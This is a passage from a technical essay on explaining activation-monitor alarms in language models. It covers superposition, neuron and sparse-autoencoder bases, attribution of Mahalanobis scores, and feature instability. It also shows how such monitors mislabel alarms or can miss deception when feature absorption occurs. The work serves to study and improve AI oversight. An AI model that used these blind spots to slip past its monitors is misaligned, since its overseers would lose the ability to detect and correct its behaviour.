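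Rarity matters because the network makes errors only when two or more concepts are active together. Suppose $b=0$ and the arrows are called A, B and C. If only A is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the network recovers the input exactly. If A and B are both active with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the network recovers each active concept at half its strength. Two or more concepts coincide on about 0.7% of inputs if each is independently active on 5% of them, and on half of inputs if each is active on half. Without the ReLU, even a single active concept would leave errors of −0.5 on the other two, and storing more concepts than dimensions would never be worthwhile.

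The researchers also measured how much of a dimension each concept receives. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the directions of concepts $i$ and $j$, their measure $D_i$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{D_i}=\sum_j\frac{|W_j|^2}{|W_i|^2}\cos^2\theta_{ij}.$$

The sum includes concept $i$ itself, which adds 1, so a concept with a dimension of its own has $D_i=1$. In the triangle, the sum is $1+0.25+0.25$, so each concept has two thirds of a dimension. In a network trained with 400 concepts and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions such as 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/3 (triangles) and 2/5 (pentagons).

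This network has no privileged basis, because rotating $W$ does not change the output. When Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the middle layer, concepts began to line up with neurons. When concepts were common, many neurons represented one concept each. As concepts became rarer, more neurons represented several, though a single network could contain both kinds. Superposition also occurred when the network had to compute something. In one experiment, a network calculated the absolute values of 100 rarely active numbers with 40 neurons, although doing this exactly takes two neurons per number.

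Many neurons in that experiment had a large weight for one concept and smaller weights for others. Their strongest firings nearly always came from the main concept, while weaker ones came from a mixture. The researchers saw a resemblance to real language models but thought it very unclear how much of the toy results would carry over.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Superposition can make an alarm report misleading even when the analyst uses the neurons that the network really computes. Suppose two neurons represent the three concepts, with

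$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad C=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

We measure each value from its normal mean, so it can be negative even for a ReLU neuron. If the concepts vary independently, each with variance 2/3, both neurons have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then $h_1^2+h_2^2$. The Shapley, corr-max and Cholesky rules all divide it into the same two squares, so the choice of rule doesn't cause the trouble in this example.

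If concept B alone rises by 4, the neurons change by −2 and 3.46, and the score is 16, well above the earlier threshold of 9.21. Neuron 1 contributes 4 (25%) and neuron 2 contributes 12 (75%). The report therefore attributes the alarm to two neurons, neither of which stands for B, even though only B changed.

| What changed | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Share of neuron 1 | Share of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
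| A rises by 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| B rises by 4 | −2 | 3.46 | 25% | 75% |
| C rises by 4 | −2 | −3.46 | 25% | 75% |
| B and C both rise by 4 | −4 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The shares are the same whether B or C rises, but the sign of neuron 2's deviation differs, so it helps to print the deviations next to the shares. In the last row, neuron 1 has the entire share, and an analyst who has labelled it "concept A" would blame the only concept that did not change. The signs help less here because a fall of 4 in A would produce the same two activations. The analyst could rule that out only by knowing that A can't fall that far.

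A neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. If two concepts lie along the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons respond to both concepts, and an anomaly in either concept is attributed 50% to each neuron. A rotation would separate the concepts completely, because there are only as many concepts as neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case along with concepts that the network represents nonlinearly and combinations of parts that are not separate features. The distinction matters in practice because no rotation can give each of three concepts its own axis in two dimensions, so separating them takes a dictionary.

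### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The most famous example, from an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Early studies of language models found few interpretable neurons. In a small one-layer model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recounts both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

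Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on research from 2024, compares 50 random neurons with 50 random SAE features, all inspected by hand, in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons were significantly less interpretable and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar result for AlexNet, an early image classifier, where principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did.

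Descriptions of neurons can also change with the dataset used to produce them, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021. Neuron 139 in layer 16 of the small model Gemma 3 270M shows how this could happen. According to *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into simpler subunits, this neuron responds both to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose. An analyst who searched web pages for its strongest activations could reasonably label it "web styling", while one who searched chat logs might never see any code.

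A neuron can score well on a description test and still respond to more than one kind of text. Neuron 543 in the same layer scored 0.93 on an automated interpretability test, although it responds to both everyday prose and mathematical notation.

### Small circuits made of neurons

The older studies mostly tested whether people could make sense of the texts on which a neuron fires. Another way to judge a basis is to count how many of its units a model needs for a particular task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this count for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

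Their examples came in pairs such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". They measured the model's preference $m$ for the correct verb form over the wrong one. From 300 training pairs they estimated how much each unit affected this preference, and they kept the units with the largest effects as a circuit $C$. On 40 new pairs, they replaced every unit outside the circuit with its average value and calculated

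$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the preference of the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when every unit has its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit preserves the whole preference. The circuit's own units were also set to their average values, which should leave almost no preference if the circuit includes every important unit.

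Circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs, even though each block has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinearity gives the neurons a privileged basis but not the outputs. The "MLP activations" that EleutherAI tested were also block outputs.

At first, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the gap. RelP calculates each unit's effect in a simplified version of the model, with the nonlinear parts frozen at their values for the current input. About 200 neurons were then enough for almost perfect results. On a task where the model must go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons represented single steps, and changing their activations changed the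 answer.

A person can read through a list of a few hundred neurons. But these experiments use hundreds of examples of the same task to explain a preference between two words. An anomaly score for a single input depends on everything unusual about that input, which may involve many tasks at once.

### Whether neurons have one job

In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reported that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. On this view, most apparent polysemanticity arises when a neuron's job expands to related inputs. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

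The 90% figure depends on judgement calls, as Cammarata acknowledges. It changes with how the auditor defines "one thing" and how many of the weaker activations they examine. One neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. A description of the neuron's "one main job" can therefore summarize it accurately but be too specific to explain a weak activation in an alarm.

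Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations in each pass through the model, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

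Keeping only the largest 7.8% of activations and switching off the rest would probably do far more damage after a random rotation. The rotated activations would resemble a Gaussian sample, in which the largest 7.8% of values hold only about 38% of the squared length. The team's analysis of what neurons compute also uses random directions as a baseline, which is the right control for any claim that a basis is special. Without that baseline, an analyst can't tell whether the neurons are readable or whether a determined reader would find a theme in the texts that most activate any direction.

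AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since most random text has nothing to do with the description. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and substitute activations that the judge had guessed from the description. For strong activations, the guesses undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

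Most of a neuron's influence came from the highest and lowest 3% of its activations. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends more on a neuron's stronger firings, and that they could describe those firings more precisely. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Other recent results are less favourable to ordinary neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transformer that uses only its strongest neurons with conventional dense ones. Descriptions of the sparse model's neurons predicted their activity with an average accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for one of the same width. Guessing gives 0.5. These dense models are experimental baselines that may have little in common with a large Qwen model, and the descriptions come from a different procedure. Still, the results suggest that a given model's neurons aren't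 necessarily readable just because Qwen's are.

A theoretical argument also supports treating neurons and the residual stream differently. Linsefors (2026, *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that compression is much more necessary in the stream, that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also notes that a method for breaking MLPs into components yielded fewer active components than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, stream coordinates remain poor units for an alarm report even if MLP neurons are good ones.

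### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron can fire in unrelated contexts and still do the same thing in all of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. They used the J-lens to read the vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J-lens as a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

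In one of their examples, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds the token "John" both when a prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The engineer in the opening example logged an attempt at credential theft, but the prompt could have been a question about the Bible. The label "adds the token John" would have been less striking but correct in both cases.

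The existing automated description of this neuron, which summarises when it is active, doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only for its negative activations, so the neuron adds its output vector with the sign flipped. Someone who interpreted the vector without checking the sign would get the neuron's effect backwards.

Shone and Dunlap also found that the neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, so labels for them may be usable at more than one depth. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although the neurons involved generally represented related concepts. An alarm that involves recalling a fact may therefore depend on many neurons, with no single neuron responsible for it.

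### Neurons as detectors

If neurons have readable functions, an engineer could put the alarm threshold directly on one of them. The explanation would then be part of the monitor, as with the SAE features that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tried this on models with public weights. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages on which they fire most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. This required no training on labelled examples.

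The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained probe can combine thousands of weak signals, and no single neuron represents that combination. Developers who already have labels will therefore probably keep the probe and use neurons to explain its alarms. But naming a single neuron will explain least in the cases where the probe does better than any neuron.

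Neurons may be more useful for finding what fine-tuning has changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. This comparison requires neurons with the same number to have the same meaning in both models. That is a reasonable assumption when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, but not when the two were trained separately.

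### How many neurons a larger model needs

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It capped the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. The number rose in all four dense families.

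| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These counts are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits because the two studies asked different questions. Arora's team asked what was necessary to choose between two verb forms, while inneratom-ai asked what was necessary to preserve nearly all of a model's predictions. The counts show that a list of the ten strongest neurons leaves out almost everything the model is using at that token, and tends to leave out more in larger models. They do not show that individual neurons are unreadable.

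The group also questions how well the original figure describes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Goodfire's test left out the expert that processes every token. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the necessary share to 12%, which is still sparse. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't yet tested this on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

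### Descriptions on unusual inputs

The choice of dataset, which undermined neuron descriptions in 2021, is also a concern in the new work. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should predict what a model does in novel situations, and asks which texts Goodfire used. The post suggests testing on gibberish, tokens that trigger strange behaviour, system prompts, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks.

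This objection is particularly relevant to activation monitors, since a distance monitor should flag several of these inputs. A description that works on 95% of ordinary passages may do worse on flagged ones, and an engineer can't infer how much worse from the ordinary result. To measure the difference, the engineer can collect past alarms, hide the neurons' activations from a judge model, and ask it to predict from the descriptions which neurons fired. The comparison should include harmless texts on the same subjects, since a judge can score well against random text by recognising the subject alone.

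### Strong firings and high shares

Even a perfect description of a neuron's strongest firings may not explain its share of an anomaly score. Suppose a monitor uses the squared diagonal Mahalanobis distance. Neuron P has a standard deviation of 0.02 and is now 0.2 above its mean, while neuron Q has a standard deviation of 1 and is now 5 above its mean. P is ten standard deviations above its mean and adds 100 to the score, while Q is five above and adds 25. The report therefore lists P first, even though its deviation is 25 times smaller than Q's and may hardly affect the model's output.

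P's activation is extreme for P but weak compared with those of other neurons on the same token, so Goodfire's sparsity test, which kept the strongest activations in each layer, would probably have switched it off. Raw activations are not a fully reliable measure of strength, because rescaling a neuron's weights can change its activation without changing the length of the vector it adds to the stream. That length, $|h_j||d_j|$, is a better measure.

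A high score can also come from many small deviations. For 14,336 independent Gaussian neurons, the diagonal squared distance on normal inputs averages 14,336, with a standard deviation of about 169. If a new kind of text raises every neuron's variance by 5%, the average score rises by 717, or more than four standard deviations. The monitor will nearly always raise an alarm, but the top neuron will typically account for only about 0.1% of the score, and its activation would be unremarkable on a normal input. Real neurons are neither independent nor Gaussian, but a list of top neurons is just as uninformative whenever the change is spread this widely.

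A neuron can also have a high share because it fails to fire in a context where it is normally active, like the coordinate $x_2$ that failed to rise in the two-dimensional example. The texts on which that neuron fires most strongly show what is missing from the flagged input, so an engineer who takes the label as a description of the input would wrongly conclude that the input contains it.

A report can guard against most of these mistakes by giving each neuron's layer and pole, its activation next to its normal range, and the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, along with the percentage of the score that the listed neurons cover together. A neuron's description is worth reading if its activation was high for that neuron, the vector it added was long, and the list covers most of the score. If the list covers only 2% of the score, the engineer will learn more from the flagged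 text than from the neurons' descriptions.

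## Naming dictionary features

When a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, an analyst who explains an alarm by listing neurons can identify the wrong concept, as in the example with three concepts and two neurons. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the hope of giving each concept its own direction. An analyst can then divide an alarm score among these directions, which together form the SAE's dictionary. The result depends on the dictionary rather than on the coordinates in which the network stores its activations, and two training runs on the same data can produce quite different dictionaries.

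### Shares for features and for the error

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes how active each feature is,

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $\sigma$ sets most of the values to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation $f_k$ by that feature's learned direction $u_k$, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$. The sum is close to the original vector but rarely equal to it. If $e$ is the difference, or reconstruction error, then

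$$x=b+\sum_k f_k\,u_k+e.$$

This equation is exact, so it also holds for averages over the normal data. Subtracting the average version gives

$$x-\mu=\sum_k(f_k-\bar f_k)\,u_k+(e-\bar e),$$

where the bars mark normal means. Now let $g=\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$. The squared Mahalanobis distance is $(x-\mu)\cdot g$, and therefore

$$d^2=\sum_k(f_k-\bar f_k)(u_k\cdot g)+(e-\bar e)\cdot g.$$

Feature $k$'s share is its activation minus its normal mean, multiplied by $u_k\cdot g$. The last term is the error's share. If the players are the features' contributions and the error, these are Shapley shares by the same argument as for coordinates.

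For a linear probe with weights $w$, the weights take the place of $g$:

$$s-\bar s=\sum_k(f_k-\bar f_k)(w\cdot u_k)+w\cdot(e-\bar e).$$

As with neurons, shares can be negative, and a feature that is usually active can have a large share because it is now at zero.

If an engineer rotates the residual stream and converts the SAE to match, $u_k$ and $g$ rotate together and every share stays the same. The shares of a group of features add up to the dot product of the group's combined vector and $g$. A dictionary that builds the same combined vector from different features therefore gives the group the same total, though it may divide that total differently among them.

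### Why the sparsity rule is a choice

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can describe the same vector in many ways, as the three arrows in the opening section showed. Determining the activations therefore requires a further rule, and SAE designers have chosen several. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. An older design uses ReLU and an L1 penalty, which increases the training loss in proportion to the sum of the activations.

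The choice of rule can determine the explanation in an alarm report. Suppose normal data have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation. A flagged vector deviates from the mean by 12 along the first axis and 4 along the second, so its score is 1.44 + 16 = 17.44. The dictionary has four directions, each with a mean activation of zero on normal data, and two pairs of them reproduce the vector exactly.

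| Directions used | Activations | Sum of activations | Shares of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 12 and 4 | 16 | 1.44 and 16.00 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) | 12.5 and 7.5 | 20 | 40.90 and −23.46 |

Both pairs use two features, so a rule that only counts active features ranks them equally, but the L1 penalty is lower for the first. The top feature accounts for 92% of the alarm in the first pair and 235% in the second, where the other feature cancels most of that contribution.

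Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that sparse activations are unique when no two lists with at most $k$ active features produce the same vector. This is called the spark condition, and the four directions above fail it for $k=2$. If two dictionaries both meet the condition and both exactly reproduce a sufficiently varied set of examples, they provably contain the same directions, apart from order and scale.

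Real SAEs fall well short of these assumptions because they leave reconstruction errors. The theorem also assumes an enormous set of examples, $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ for $n$ features with $k$ active at once. That is 940,800 examples for 16 features with three active, and the count has more than 300 digits for 16,384 features with 64 active. Uniqueness may still hold with far less data. In a simulation with those 16 features in eight dimensions and 50,000 examples, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the older design.

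### Different random seeds

On real activations, the starting weights alone make a large difference to which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, and counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

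Comparing more SAE training runs finds matches for more features, but only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. If such a feature is at the top of an alarm report, an engineer who retrains the SAE will have to explain the same alarm using different features.

A feature with a convincing label may not recur in another run. One feature in the Pythia experiment fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only about 0.10 and seemed to fire on fragments of longer words.

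In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. They also trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features from these SAEs recurred, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well.

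This selection of their results shows that the SAE's design matters a lot. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE design | Average active features | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
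| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Longer training reduces the number of unstable features at first, but about 8% remained in the TopK setting after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable features, and sets of these unstable ones four times as large. Losing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable features' descriptions were also more often about surface patterns, such as particular substrings or punctuation.

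The unstable features from different runs also span much the same subspace, although their individual directions differ. The team reproduced this in a simulation with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features nearly always recurred, while those in the plane recurred about a quarter of the time. An SAE can apparently divide such a plane in many ways, much as an analyst can rotate the axes within a block. This is a reason to report the group's total share.

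### Why the top of a ranking can be the least stable part

Instability can affect even the features that matter most, although these tend to recur. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked TopK features by how much removing each one raised the model's loss. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, on average, compared with between 19 and 27 of 50 random features.

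Outlier dimensions in the residual stream cause this. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, these dimensions put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with one feature or with several tilted features whose perpendicular components cancel, like the second pair in the earlier table. Each run learned a different set of 38 to 106 tilted features.

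The effect of adding an L1 penalty to the TopK objective supports this explanation. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When Delisle and Tan looked at whole dictionaries, they also found a weak tendency for important features to recur. The tilted features make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so the random sets that Gerasimov's team switched off would usually have contained few of them. That team also normalised the activations before training, which may have weakened the effect.

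A feature's effect on the loss differs from its share of an alarm. A Mahalanobis monitor gives little weight to a direction in which normal activations vary this much. But the sideways parts of the tilted features can point in directions with little variance, which produced the shares of 235% and −135% in the example.

An engineer who has trained only one SAE can estimate which of its features would recur in another training run. A classifier in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses six statistics from a single run to predict stability with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. In the same experiments, about 64% of features were stable when 64 were active at a time, 56% when 128 were active, and almost none when 256 were active.

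### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Someone also has to choose how many features the dictionary contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight GPT-2 SAEs that ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Features with a close counterpart tended to make it worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice.

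A larger dictionary adds new features. It also replaces old ones with narrower versions, which researchers call feature splitting. It can also merge separate features into one. For example, a dictionary can describe objects in three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for each object. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one active feature per object, so a sparsity rule favours it.

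Leask and colleagues looked for merged features by training a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. These parts resembled the features of smaller SAEs, but the decomposition explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions. They concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible features, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task.

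### One alarm under two dictionaries

Suppose a small dictionary has a broad "hacking" feature with direction $b$. In a larger dictionary, training has split this feature into "password cracking", "network scanning" and "malware". Their directions are $0.8b+0.6u_1$, $0.8b+0.6u_2$ and $0.8b+0.6u_3$, where $b$, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are perpendicular unit directions. For simplicity, assume that the normal data are uncorrelated with variance 1 in every direction, and that all the features have a normal mean of zero. The score is then the squared length of the deviation, and $g$ equals the deviation.

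A flagged response activates the narrow features with strengths 2, 2 and 1. The deviation is

$$4b+1.2u_1+1.2u_2+0.6u_3,$$

and the score is 19.24, above the 99% threshold of 13.28 for four dimensions.

| Dictionary | Part | Activation | Share | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Hacking | 4 | 16.00 | 83% |
| Small | Reconstruction error | – | 3.24 | 17% |
| Large | Password cracking | 2 | 7.84 | 41% |
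| Large | Network scanning | 2 | 7.84 | 41% |
| Large | Malware | 1 | 3.56 | 19% |
| Large | Reconstruction error | – | 0 | 0% |

Both reports are correct, but they could lead to different decisions. If the software prints only features that account for at least half the score, it will print "hacking" with the small dictionary and nothing with the large one. An engineer who compares the top percentages might also think the cause is clearer in the first report.

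Suppose another response activates only "password cracking", with strength 5. The deviation is $4b+3u_1$ and the score is 25. The small dictionary again gives "hacking" an activation of 4 and a share of 16, so the two alarms look alike apart from the error, whose share is now 9. The large dictionary assigns the whole score to "password cracking".

Reporting families of related features brings the two dictionaries' explanations closer together. Leask and colleagues link features from different GPT-2 dictionaries whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. Each narrow feature here has a similarity of 0.8 with "hacking", so all four belong to one family. For the first alarm, the family's share is 16 with the small dictionary and 19.24 with the large one. The remaining difference is the detail the small dictionary leaves in the error.

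### Absorption

Splitting can also cause a broad feature not to fire on some tokens that fit its name. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined a feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that fired on most tokens starting with S. It didn't fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. A narrower feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that part, switching off the narrow feature no longer significantly affected the model's spelling answer.

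If one concept never occurs without another, an SAE can represent both with one active feature instead of two and still reconstruct the activations perfectly. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and they show with a small simulation that the sparsity rule causes it. They found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

Absorption can remove a relevant concept from the list in an alarm report. Suppose two perpendicular concepts each rise by 3 in the simplified data above, which gives a score of 18. If each concept has its own feature, each feature's share is 9. If the narrow feature has absorbed the broad one, its direction is (0.71, 0.71), its activation is 4.24, and its share is the full 18. The broad feature's share is then zero, even though its concept accounts for half the score.

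The consequences are worse for a monitor that applies its threshold to the broad feature itself. Such a monitor could miss a case of deception if a narrower feature, perhaps for one kind of lie, had absorbed the broad one. Testing the monitor on varied examples of deception might reveal the missed cases, but examining the feature's strongest activations would not.

### Making dictionaries more consistent

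Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely measure and report how well a dictionary's features recur. Their measure pairs the features of two dictionaries one to one and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M reached about 0.80 with training settings chosen to maximize this average.

Features that fired between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of only 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent features. A monitor is meant to detect rare events, so the features that would best describe those events may be among the least reproducible.

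Song's team also found TopK SAEs more consistent than the older ReLU SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov's team, and Delisle and Tan all found the reverse. One reason is that Song's ReLU SAEs had more features that almost never fired, which lowered their average consistency.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) changed the SAE itself, requiring every direction to stay close to a weighted average of real activation vectors. They used 32,000 cluster centres in place of the full data. On the image model DINOv2, this raised the average similarity between matched features from 0.54 to 0.93, while explained variance fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%. According to their published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres also share a starting point. This may account for some of the improvement.

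Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the features that recurred most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred was between 4% and 39.5% without this change and between 73% and 99.5% with it.

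Paulo and Belrose treat SAE features as a useful way to divide up the activations and do not claim that they are the model's true units. Song and colleagues reply that even such a division is more useful if its parts are stable. That seems right for alarm reports, since engineers need to compare alarms across software updates. But stability alone does not make a feature meaningful. The coordinates of the residual stream are the same every time someone reads the same model, yet most of them are poor units for an explanation.

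### SAE features compared with plain probes

If SAE features matched the concepts that matter, we might expect detectors built on them to do well with little data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 classification tasks and activations from Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAE probes with ordinary methods, such as logistic regression, that used the activations directly. The SAE probes used up to 128 features, chosen by comparing their average activations in the two classes.

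For each task, the researchers selected the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also did not help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. When the training data contained incorrect labels, SAE probes showed no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression.

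SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. In one of these tests, the probe had to recognise the phrase "living room" after a change of language. One of its eight features apparently responded to scientific equipment. Keeping only the feature that a language model judged most relevant from the descriptions raised the AUROC by 0.024. A readable dictionary can therefore help an engineer find a bad reason for an alarm, even if it doesn't produce the best detector.

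These tests used SAEs from 2024. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that differences in design and evaluation make it hard to generalise about SAEs. But Chanin and colleagues also found no SAE feature that recognised first letters as well as a linear probe did, and Shone and Dunlap found a similar disadvantage for single neurons. A team with labelled examples can keep its plain probe and use the SAE only to divide the score among its features.

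### When the error carries the alarm

The reconstruction error also gets a share in the division, and this can be most of the score even when the SAE looks accurate. In the two-dimensional example from the opening section, a dictionary whose only feature follows the long axis of the ellipse explains 90% of the normal variance. But for the flagged point (2, 0), that axis contributes only 1.11 of the total score of 11.11, so the error accounts for 90% of the score.

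Explained variance can be even more misleading in a real model. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, nearly all of which lies along the dominant direction, but they left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. A Mahalanobis monitor gives most weight to directions in which normal data vary little, so what set off an alarm could easily lie in the part the SAEs failed to explain.

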